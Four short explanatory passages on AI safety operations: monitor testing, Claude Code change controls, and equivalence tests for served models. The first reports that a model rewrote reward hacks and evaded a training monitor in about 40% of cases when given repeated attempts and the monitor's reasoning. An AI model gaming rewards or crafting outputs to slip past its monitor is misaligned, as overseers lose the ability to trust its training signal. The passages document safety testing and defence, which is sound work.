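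Anthropic tested its training monitor with planted reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly). The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe, but it was unreliable on some, such as completing only the graded part of a task. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably detected. None escaped a severe rating when the model had a single attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor.

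The new change controls for Claude Code include evaluations for every change to the system prompt, along with trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might reduce quality. More Anthropic staff will also use the exact version that customers have. These measures would have given the company a better chance of noticing the reasoning bug, which was harder to detect partly because staff used an internal version.

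Equivalence tests check whether the served model behaves like the tested one. In Plumbline's version, engineers load the exported model and the original into the same serving engine and require both to behave the same way. The operator of a public service could go further by regularly sending it a fixed set of prompts and comparing the token probabilities with those recorded during the safety evaluations. A single comparison can reveal a fault, whereas a change in an evaluation score reveals one only if it is larger than chance would explain. If a fault affects 1% of requests and shifts the probabilities by more than rounding does, 300 randomly routed prompts have a 95% chance of finding it, compared with the 630,000 tasks needed to detect it in the score.

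The service would need enough prompts for each combination of model and chip type, since a fault may affect only one. It should also send them by the same route as customers' requests, because prompts sent straight to a correctly configured server would have missed the routing error of August 2025.
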